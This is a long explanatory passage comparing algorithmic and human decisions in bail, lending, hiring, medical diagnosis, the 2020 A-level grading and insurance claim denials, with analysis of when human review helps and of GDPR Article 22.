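The policy could have cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Out of 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed about 264, and about 112 of those they released missed court. The policy could have reduced the number who missed court to about 84, or the number jailed to about 153. The researchers also found that it could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

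Judges did worse than the model because they often misjudged who was risky. They released nearly half of the 1% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, and 56% of those released missed court. Strict judges seem to have drawn their extra detainees from the whole range of risk, not just from the riskiest people.

### Defendants whom nobody released

These figures depend on knowing how defendants behave after release, and nobody can observe that for defendants who are kept in jail. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome a model learns to predict, and here an earlier human decision determines which labels anyone can see. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they refuse.

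Ignoring the missing outcomes of jailed defendants can make a model look more accurate than it is. Suppose two men have the same charge, age and record, but one behaves menacingly in court. The judge jails him and releases the other, who returns for his court date. A model that uses only the file will predict that both men were safe to release. If the judge was right about the menacing man, that prediction is wrong for him, but the data won't show the error because he was never released.

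Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by using differences in judges' leniency. Judges in the same court get similar cases, more or less by chance, so the researchers could start with the people whom lenient judges had released and ask whom the model would have jailed instead. Here is an invented example with 100 similar defendants in each row:

| Who decides | Jailed | Released | Released and missed court |
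|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judges | 10 | 90 | 14 |
| Strict judges | 20 | 80 | 12 |
| Lenient judges, then the model jails 10 more | 20 | 80 | 9 |

The model picks the 10 riskiest of the 90 people whom the lenient judges released. Five of those 10 missed court, so jailing all 10 would have reduced the number who missed court from 14 to 9. Strict judges jailed the same total number of people, but 12 of the people they released missed court. The comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, because the lenient judges had released everyone whose outcome it uses.

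The method can test jailing more people than lenient judges do, but not releasing anyone whom even lenient judges jail. To get the 24.7% and 41.9%, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar files to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that some defendants have no realistic chance of release, perhaps because the law makes them ineligible for bail, so there may be no comparable released defendants to learn from. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) adds that every method of filling in the missing outcomes relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. Judges probably do misrank many defendants, but the size of the gain is much less certain.

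### A bail tool that did worse

Existing bail software is often much cruder than that model. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which many American courts use, is a checklist that scores defendants on their age and criminal history. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly determined whether the judge saw the PSA's recommendation.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) uses the trial to compare the judge with the tool. When the judge decided without seeing the tool's recommendation, the two disagreed in about 30% of cases. In about 21% of all cases, the tool recommended cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, while the judge accepted a signed promise to return. The judge was harsher in only about 9%. The researchers concluded that replacing the judge with the tool, or with a language model, would have made the decisions worse.

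This is compatible with the New York result. The PSA uses only a few facts, and its recommendation also depends on how much risk officials will accept. A tool can rank defendants quite well and still recommend cash bail far too often. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of the same trial, suggested that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the community considered missed hearings and new crimes very harmful.

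In an experiment by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 400 people recruited online read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would commit another crime within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment with nearly identical results, but found that the algorithms' lead grew when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get that feedback. Algorithms also did better than people when the files contained more information.

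### Loans, jobs and diagnoses

In at least one lending study, by Mark Jansen, Hieu Nguyen and Amin Shams, a car lender assigned applications at random to software or human underwriters. The loans the software underwrote were about 10% more profitable, and its advantage was greater for complex loans, where one might expect a person to do better. A profitable decision isn't always good for the borrower, since a lender can also make money by charging her more.

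A lending model can also be wrong about whole groups of people. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from a large American online platform. The platform's model overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers. Loans to men and to Black borrowers were therefore less profitable, which suggests that those borrowers got relatively good prices. If a model predicts that 10% of a group of women will default and only 8% do, those women are charged for more risk than they pose.

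Lenders leave race and gender out of their models to comply with fair lending laws. Coots and colleagues show that including them would correct the models' errors, so a rule against treating people differently can make women pay more for loans than their repayment record justifies. But the audit didn't include human underwriters, who might also overestimate women's risk.

Job applicants at PSG whom an AI interviewed got more offers than those interviewed by people, and were at least as likely to stay in the job. But results in hiring depend on the algorithm's design. *Hiring as Exploration*, by Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman, compared two algorithms with the people who screened CVs at a large American company. One algorithm favoured applicants who resembled previous successes. The people it chose were more likely to be hired if interviewed, but far fewer of them were Black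 or Hispanic. The other gave extra credit to kinds of applicants the company knew little about, to learn how they would do. It also beat the human screeners, and it selected a more diverse group. The extra credit partly addressed the problem of selective labels, because an employer that never interviews a certain kind of applicant never finds out whether it is wrong about them.

Language models have done very well on written medical cases. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors using their normal resources had a median score of 74% on diagnostic reasoning, and GPT-4 working alone scored 92%. In 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that their system correctly diagnosed up to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 doctors averaged about 20% on a selection of them. The researchers didn't let the doctors look anything up, which they could do in a clinic, so the real gap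 is probably smaller. The cases also came already written up, whereas a practising doctor has to get the facts from the patient, who may be frightened and leave out her most important symptom.

### Language models as judges

Legal decisions are harder to score because people disagree about what makes one good. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed precedent or departed from it. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students who had done the same experiment behaved like the model.

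In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary they had a chatbot write and then edited, Posner and Saran (2025) report that no instructions changed how the model treated sympathetic facts. Even when told to consider sympathy, it would acknowledge those facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. They see this as a limitation of the model, because they think experienced judges are generally better at judging than students are. That assumes experience improves judges' decisions rather than just making judges more confident about departing from the law. A defendant who is unlikely to get sympathy might well prefer the model.

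In an April 2026 lecture, Posner described a second experiment about which jurisdiction's law should apply to a dispute. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes. He still wants people to decide the close cases: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". This is a reason to want someone accountable, even if that person is no more accurate than the AI.

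Language models' sentences also varied much less than judges' did in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*. The study had GPT, Gemini and Claude sentence the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, and compared their sentences with those that 123 retired judges gave in the same cases. It measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, so it couldn't detect a mistake that most of the judges shared.

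Some of the weaker results come from older models. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) gave several models the qualifying exam for Poland's public procurement appeal board. Given relevant documents, GPT-4.1 answered up to 88.4% of the test questions correctly, but the written rulings cited provisions that were irrelevant or didn't exist. *Street-Level AI* (2025) asked models to rank homeless households by their need for housing help. The rankings varied between models and between runs of the same model, and they poorly predicted which households caseworkers had helped. Official vulnerability scores also predicted caseworkers' decisions poorly, so the mismatch doesn't prove the models wrong, but a household has good reason to complain if its place in the queue changes when somebody reruns the software.

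A persuasive ruling can still be wrong. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) asked models to reason through cases from the European Court of Human Rights and predict the results. People rated how comprehensive the reasoning was, and their ratings had essentially no correlation with whether the model had predicted the court's decision correctly (r = 0.08). An applicant refused by software therefore can't infer much from a thorough explanation about whether the decision was correct.

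### Predicting the wrong thing

A model can be accurate and still lead to bad decisions if it predicts the wrong thing. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as more attention from nurses. The software was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

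Cost understated how sick Black patients were. Sicker people generally need more treatment, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

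The researchers estimated that if the software had treated equally sick patients equally, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those it referred automatically, up from 17.7%. No amount of extra data would have fixed this while the software was still predicting cost. The researchers worked with the manufacturer to make it predict a combination of cost and health instead, which removed most of the bias.

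People can also pursue the wrong goal, like a manager who promotes whoever stays latest at the office, but a company can sell one model built for the wrong goal to hundreds of hospitals. A lender may build its model to predict profit rather than repayment, and the model may then reject a reliable borrower because she always pays early and generates little interest. Correcting the facts in her file would not change the result, so she would need a reviewer who judged her application by a different goal.

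### Ten lenders and one model

Using the same model everywhere also means that everyone makes the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten lenders has a 70% chance of refusing an applicant. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refuse her is:

> 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028, or 2.8%

If all ten lenders use the same model, the chance that all ten refuse an applicant is 70%, because anyone refused by one is refused by the rest. Each lender is as strict as before, but out of 1,000 such applicants, 700 would find no loan, compared with about 28 if the lenders decided independently. If five lenders shared a model and the other five decided independently, the chance of refusal by all ten would be 0.7⁶, so about 118 of the 1,000 would find no loan.

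Real lenders never decide quite independently, and often they should reach the same decision. Ten sensible underwriters would all refuse someone with no income and a string of defaults. Variation between lenders also helps people who ought to be refused. If all 1,000 applicants were going to default, about 972 would still find an independent lender willing to approve them. The harm from a shared model falls on people it rejects who would have repaid, since no other lender will approve them.

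A refused borrower can have good reason to want a different decision-maker, even a less accurate one. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the people who would repay and a human underwriter refuses 20%. A woman the model has wrongly refused gains nothing by applying to another lender that uses the same model. If the underwriter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the underwriter has an 80% chance of approving her. Her chance is lower if the underwriter relies mostly on the same credit score as the model.

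The employers or lenders can be worse off too. In 2021, Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all adopt one algorithm can make worse hires overall, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgement. When employers rank applicants separately, one may spot a good candidate whom another missed.

The different decider could be another model, since two models can be about equally accurate and still disagree about an individual. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) used two such models to score applicants to a selective American university. A lender could use a second model for appeals, which would probably cost far less than an underwriter.

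Switching to another company's language model may not help much, however. In a 2025 analysis of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), models' answers to legal questions varied much less than people's. The models' answers were reliably higher or lower than people's on 19 questions, although the difference was extreme on only four. On one of those four, about detaining immigrants, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of pairings. Low noise is normally an advantage, but if the models all lean the wrong way, asking a second one will mostly produce the same mistake.

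### The A-level grades of 2020

According to the University of Chicago Law School's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, Eric Posner had ChatGPT mark a contracts exam that he had already marked, and found a very high correlation between its grades and his. England cancelled A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places, in 2020 because of the pandemic, so somebody had to predict how students would have done.

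Teachers gave each student the grade they expected the student to get and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, worried that teachers would be too generous, so it used an algorithm to adjust the results. For a large class, the algorithm used the teachers' ranking but not their grades. It took the school's results in that subject over the previous few years, adjusted them for how well that year's students had done in earlier exams, and assigned the resulting grades to students in rank order.

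Suppose this gave a class of 20 students two As, eight Bs and ten Cs. The student ranked third would get a B, however good she was, because of how earlier students at her school had done. In very small classes, which are more common in private schools, the algorithm used the teachers' grades unchanged.

The Guardian reported on results day that the A-level grading algorithm had lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher assessments by at least one grade and raised 2.2%. It lowered 3.5% by two grades or more. Yet Whittaker (2020) reports in *A-level results 2020* that the share of top grades in England rose by 2.4 percentage points from the year before. The results students protested against were therefore slightly more generous overall than the previous year's.

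The government gave in four days later, and students received the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. About 38% of grades in England were an A or A*, up from about 25% in 2019. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports that two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result upgraded.

The evidence on whether the algorithm was biased against poorer students is mixed. Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) notes that it pushed a higher proportion of them below a C, although Ofqual said there was no evidence of systematic bias. A later report, described in Ofqual's *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), concluded that students from poorer families had been treated fairly. Both findings could be right if teachers had overestimated poorer students' grades by more than other students', because an accurate correction would then have lowered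 more of their grades. But the algorithm could still have been unfair to an outstanding student at a school that had never had one.

The teachers' grades were too high on average but don't seem to have created new unfairness between groups. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* found that the grades were about half a grade higher than previous years' results, while most relationships between grades and students' characteristics hadn't changed substantially.

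A measure of overall accuracy doesn't show which kind of error was worse. In an invented example, teachers' grades are half a grade too high on average, which adds 0.5² = 0.25 to the mean squared error. An algorithm with the right average would add the same amount if it got one grade in four wrong by a full grade, with half of those errors too high and half too low. Teachers' real grades also contained individual errors. Inflation is spread across everyone, while an individual error can deprive a particular student of her university place.

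For a strong student at a school with a poor record, the algorithm was clearly worse. She could lose a university place because of other people's exam results, with none of her own to point to. The teachers' inflated grades were worse for universities that had too many qualified students, and for students whose own teachers had graded more strictly than others. They also hurt the following year's applicants, since some places had gone to students who deferred. Universities could make room for some of the extra students, so the teachers' grades were probably the less harmful mistake that summer.

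Neither method helped a student whose teacher had underrated her. The algorithm relied on that teacher's ranking, and when the government abandoned the algorithm, her only alternative was the same teacher's grade.

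## What changes when a person reviews a machine's decision

When a refused borrower pays $75 for a review, the underwriter usually knows that the software has already rejected the application. Together, the underwriter and the software could make better decisions than either would alone, because the software weighs facts consistently and the underwriter can add facts it didn't have. They could also do worse than the software alone if the underwriter confirms its mistakes and reverses its correct refusals.

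In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. People helped by an AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better.

American health insurers are useful for studying what happens to real cases under review, because they handle tens of millions of requests a year and have to publish some of the results.

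### Which requests reach a doctor

Insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning they must agree to pay for a treatment before the patient gets it. UnitedHealth Group's chief financial officer told reporters in July 2026 that AI doesn't determine whether the company approves or denies care. Stacie Sutter, an executive at a firm that handles billing for hospitals and doctors, considers such statements technically true, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Software approves the straightforward requests and sends the rest to a clinician, so it determines which requests can be denied. Sutter isn't neutral, since her customers are the people whose requests insurers turn down, but Cigna describes a similar sorting process in its own defence.

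This arrangement protects patients from mistaken refusals by the software, which can only approve requests. But the doctor sees only the requests it didn't approve, and may come to expect that most of them deserve refusal. Without seeing the approved requests, she also can't tell whether the software treats similar patients differently.

### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna's PXDX system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, uses a simple list of the tests and treatments that Cigna will pay for with each diagnosis. When a claim didn't match the list, the software marked it for refusal and sent it to a company doctor to sign. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Ten minutes on each claim would have taken 50,000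 hours. One former Cigna doctor described signing 50 refusals in ten seconds.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he was short of vitamin D. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his medical record and ruled that Cigna should pay.

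Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a joint court filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna* (2025), the company says that PXDX speeds up approvals and that medical directors review the claims it flags. The claims were for care that patients had already received, so a refusal cost them money rather than treatment. The lawsuit continues, and *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs asked the court in October to let them represent three million people.

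The sums help explain why nobody spent longer on each review. In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to its PXDX list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Former executives said that the usual review, by a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars per refusal. That was more than a refusal would save, so Cigna had been paying for the test without looking at the files. Refusing these claims was profitable only if the review took almost no time and few patients objected. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PXDX refusal.

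Reviewers gave more expensive requests more attention, though perhaps not enough. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients’ Cases Too Quickly*, describe Debby Day, who reviewed cases for Cigna for nearly 15 years. She found files with the wrong name, body part or disease. In one, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed tests for epilepsy. Day corrected the file, preventing a near-certain denial. She says her bosses, who tracked her time by the minute, told her to work faster.

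### Following the machine

Reviewers with plenty of time can still accept a machine's output without checking it, a tendency called automation bias. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. About 80% of their readings were correct when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced radiologists got only about 20% right and the most experienced about 45%.

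Training in using AI doesn't seem to prevent this. In a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors with such training diagnosed written cases with ChatGPT's advice. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%, while those who got sound advice scored 85%. The trial had no group working unaided, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than trusting bad advice.

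Reviewers may also follow a machine to protect themselves. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges did and didn't receive an algorithm's recommendation. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright attributes this to judges being able to share the blame with the algorithm if the defendant goes on to commit a crime. Similarly, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to jail high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, and the judges returned to their old habits soon after the election.

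The same motive would work against a refused borrower. An underwriter who overrules the software will have to answer for the loan if it goes bad. If she confirms a mistaken refusal, nobody will find out that the applicant would have repaid.

### Overruling the machine

Human reviewers do overrule machines, but their decisions are often worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in an American city who could overrule an algorithm's recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random.

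To see how poor that is, suppose an algorithm would release 100 defendants, 15 of whom would miss court. A judge who jails ten of the 100 at random will, on average, jail one or two who would have missed court and eight or nine who would have turned up. A judge who can tell which defendants are risky should do much better.

The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness when they overruled it. They seem to have made better use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. Discretion can therefore improve on an algorithm, but defendants cannot choose to have one of these judges.

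Managers also did badly when they overruled a hiring test. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) followed 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire whomever they liked. An earlier version of the paper, covering 131 of the firms' locations, found that workers stayed about 15% longer after the firms adopted the test. Managers who made more exceptions, for example by hiring a yellow applicant when a green one was available, had workers who left sooner. These managers might have been choosing people who worked harder but left earlier, although the researchers found no evidence of that.

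Judges sometimes override a risk score for reasons other than improving the prediction. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges responded to the scores, but public safety did not detectably improve and imprisonment did not fall. One reason, according to the paper's 2019 version, is that judges were consistently lenient with young defendants, who are among the most likely to reoffend. Many people think the young are less to blame for their crimes, and a judge who agrees may knowingly accept the higher risk. Counting her decision as an error assumes that a sentence should depend only on risk.

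Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had 180 radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the predictions were confident but got worse when they were uncertain. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based on the same image, which can make agreement seem like stronger evidence than it is. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case to either the AI or a radiologist rather than to both.

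The same difficulty arises with language models. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, only two points more than doctors who couldn't, although the model alone scored far higher.

The most encouraging evidence on human review comes from Allegheny County, where a technical fault made child-welfare software miscalculate some families' risk scores for a time. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that the staff who screened calls were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. They could look up many of the records behind the score and had heard the caller's allegation themselves, so they didn't have to rely on it.

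### Appeals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance that the US government pays for, mostly for people aged 65 and over. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in whole or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Out of every 1,000 denials, therefore, 885 were not appealed, 93 were at least partly overturned on appeal, and 22 were upheld.

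The figures for 2025 cover only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that these insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. KFF weighted these averages by each plan's membership, so the apparent rise in denials and fall in reversals may not be real. Reversal rates also varied widely among insurers. Centene reversed more than 90% of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40%. None of these figures separates denials that involved software from those that didn't.

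Denials are far more common for the expensive care that some patients need after leaving hospital. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two investigations by the inspector general of the US health department:

| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
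| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Insurers denied relatively few requests for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, but they reversed nearly all the denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. The HHS inspector general concludes in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* that some patients had been refused care they needed, and worries about the 82% of denials that nobody appealed.

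That worry is reasonable, but the 95% figure doesn't measure the share of denials that were mistaken. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Some denials were also correct given the information the insurer had, and were reversed because a doctor sent in a missing document.

Insurers also have their own reasons to reverse a denial. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public star rating. An insurer that expects few appeals may find it easier to concede them all. Appeals succeed less often in insurance markets without this automatic step. The success rate is 47% in privately run Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal government's insurance marketplace. Those plans cover different people and treatments, so the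 threat of outside review may explain only part of the difference.

### The "90% error rate"

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth treats reversed denials as errors. It concerns nH Predict, software from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care by comparing her with six million earlier patients. According to Medscape's *UHC Accused of Using AI to Skirt Doctor Orders, Deny Claims*, the plaintiffs infer a 90% error rate from the share of denials reversed on review. They also claim that only 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures applied to 100,000 denials, 200 would be appealed and 180 reversed, and nobody would know whether the 99,800 that were not appealed were right.

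The 2024 figures for all Medicare Advantage denials leave nearly as much uncertainty. Even if every appeal reached the correct result, the share of denials that were at least partly wrong could be anywhere from 9%, if all the unappealed denials were right, to 98%, if all the unappealed denials were wrong.

Appeals may also leave mistakes in place, and those denials would be counted as correct in a table of reversals. The lawsuit is brought in the name of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his care while, according to the complaint, a physical therapist's notes still described his muscles as paralysed and weak. He appealed and lost, then paid about $150,000 for care until he died.

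It isn't clear that the software made these decisions. UnitedHealth says that doctors decide what is medically necessary and that nH Predict only helps to plan a patient's care. The advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered says in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that naviHealth's internal documents set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the software's projections. For a projected stay of 20 days, the margin would be about five hours, although the target may have applied to averages. Under such a target, a doctor could formally have the final say but very little room to depart from the projection. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al v. UnitedHealth Group Inc* (2026), left the dispute about who decides for later in the case.

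The same court order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. But the court also accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals, where its denial rates were highest, at 68% and 73%. Something other than nH Predict must explain those denials, and a policy of refusing requests would be enough to explain them.

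### When a reviewer adds mistakes

A reviewer can reverse many refusals and still leave more mistakes than she found. Suppose that software refuses 100 people, and ten of the refusals are mistaken. A reviewer looks at all 100. She reverses 60% of the mistaken refusals, but also 15% of the correct ones:

| | Mistaken refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed | 6 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
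| Upheld | 4 | 76.5 | 80.5 |

She has corrected six mistakes and made 13.5 new ones, so the total rises from 10 to 17.5. She is four times as likely to reverse a mistaken refusal as a correct one, but more than two-thirds of her reversals are wrong because there are far more correct refusals than mistaken ones.

Her review reduces the number of mistakes only if:

> Share of correct refusals reversed < share of mistaken refusals reversed × (number of mistaken refusals ÷ number of correct refusals)

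The limit here is 0.6 × (10 ÷ 90), or about 6.7%. If the software were worse, and 30 of its 100 refusals were mistaken, the limit would be about 25.7%. The same reviewer would then correct 18 mistakes and make 10.5, reducing the total from 30 to 22.5. She reduces the total number of mistakes whenever more than a fifth of the refusals are mistaken. A lender that improves its software but not its reviewers could therefore end up with reviewers who make its decisions worse.

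Counting mistakes treats them as equally bad, but often they aren't. Refusing rehabilitation to someone who has had a stroke is usually worse than paying for a stay they didn't strictly need. If each mistaken refusal does more than 2.25 times as much harm as each mistaken approval, the reviewer in the first example is worth having, because the six mistaken refusals she corrects outweigh the 13.5 mistaken approvals she makes. A lender would probably consider mistaken approvals worse, since a bad loan can lose more than a good one earns.

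Every refused person gains from asking for a review. If a loan is worth $2,000 to a borrower, a 60% chance of reversal is worth $1,200 when the software wrongly refused her, and a 15% chance is worth $300 when it was right. Both are well above a $75 fee, so demand for reviews and customers' satisfaction with them would be just as strong if the reviewers were adding mistakes overall.

### Oversight as an excuse

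The legal and policy scholar Ben Green argues that requiring a person to check a machine can do harm even when the person changes nothing. In a 2022 article, he examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. People often doubt that an algorithm is fit for a serious decision, but a promise that an official will check its output eases those doubts, so the agency goes ahead and uses it. Reviewers can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes, however, so the public gets the flawed system it was worried about. When something goes wrong, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who checked the output.

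Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then give the public a chance to reject the plan. This would shift the burden from the clerk who reviews the cases to the people who bought the software.

His account fits PXDX well. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and Cigna's refusals carried a doctor's signature. The experiments on human oversight of sentencing and bail suggest that the public might accept that signature as enough human oversight.

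Reviewers do sometimes help, however. In Michigan, false findings of fraud were about half as common when employees took part. The two groups of cases may have differed, but an agency that removed its employees for failing to catch every mistake might well have wrongly accused more people. Green's demand for evidence is the stronger part of his argument, because it would apply whether a reviewer does nothing or does some good.

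### What makes a review worth having

A human review is most likely to improve a decision when the reviewer has information the machine lacked. In Agarwal's study, radiologists' judgements improved when they saw a patient's history, but not when they saw the AI's assessment. A refused borrower should therefore send evidence the software didn't have, rather than only ask for another look.

Reviewers also need time, and firms will be reluctant to pay for it when each case is worth little. Firms could instead review fewer cases properly. Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 refusals. In that time they could have reviewed 600 of them for ten minutes each, enough to find out how often the list was wrong.

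A reviewer should also be independent of the machine and of whoever gains from the refusal. A second doctor employed by Cigna rejected Van Terheyden's appeal, but a doctor who didn't work for the company granted it. Independence from the machine is harder to arrange, because a reviewer who has seen its answer can't forget it, but she can write down her own view before she looks. In experiments that Zana Buçinca and colleagues published in 2021, such measures made people less likely to follow an AI's wrong advice, though people liked the most effective versions least.

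Finally, reviewers need to find out when they were wrong. Appeals give them a little feedback, but only about the patients who complain. An insurer could learn much more by picking 400 denials at random, including those nobody had appealed, and paying outside doctors to decide them without seeing the first decision. If the doctors disagreed with 10% of the sample, the figure for all denials would probably be between 7% and 13%. The outside doctors would also make mistakes, so two of them should review some of the cases. The insurer could do the same with reversals to learn how many were mistakes.

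## Laws that give people a human decision by right

When software refuses someone a loan in the European Union, the applicant can ask the lender to have a person review the decision, and the lender can't normally charge for it. Other laws, most of them recent, give people similar rights in settings such as health insurance and delivery work. These rights don't depend on ability to pay, but firms still decide how many reviewers to hire and how long each one spends on a file.

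### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

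A firm may still let software decide alone in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or carrying out a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore mostly provides human review after an automated decision, rather than a human decision from the start. The firm normally has a month to respond, much longer than the four-day wait in the loan example.

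The GDPR also makes the review free, unless the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a draft reform, keeps that rule. A European lender that charged €75 to review a purely automated refusal would therefore usually be breaking the law.

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign each refusal. Under EU regulators' 2018 guidance, this works only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. Cigna's doctors, at 1.2 seconds a claim, would presumably fail that test, but to establish that, a regulator would have to find out how long they spent on reviews.

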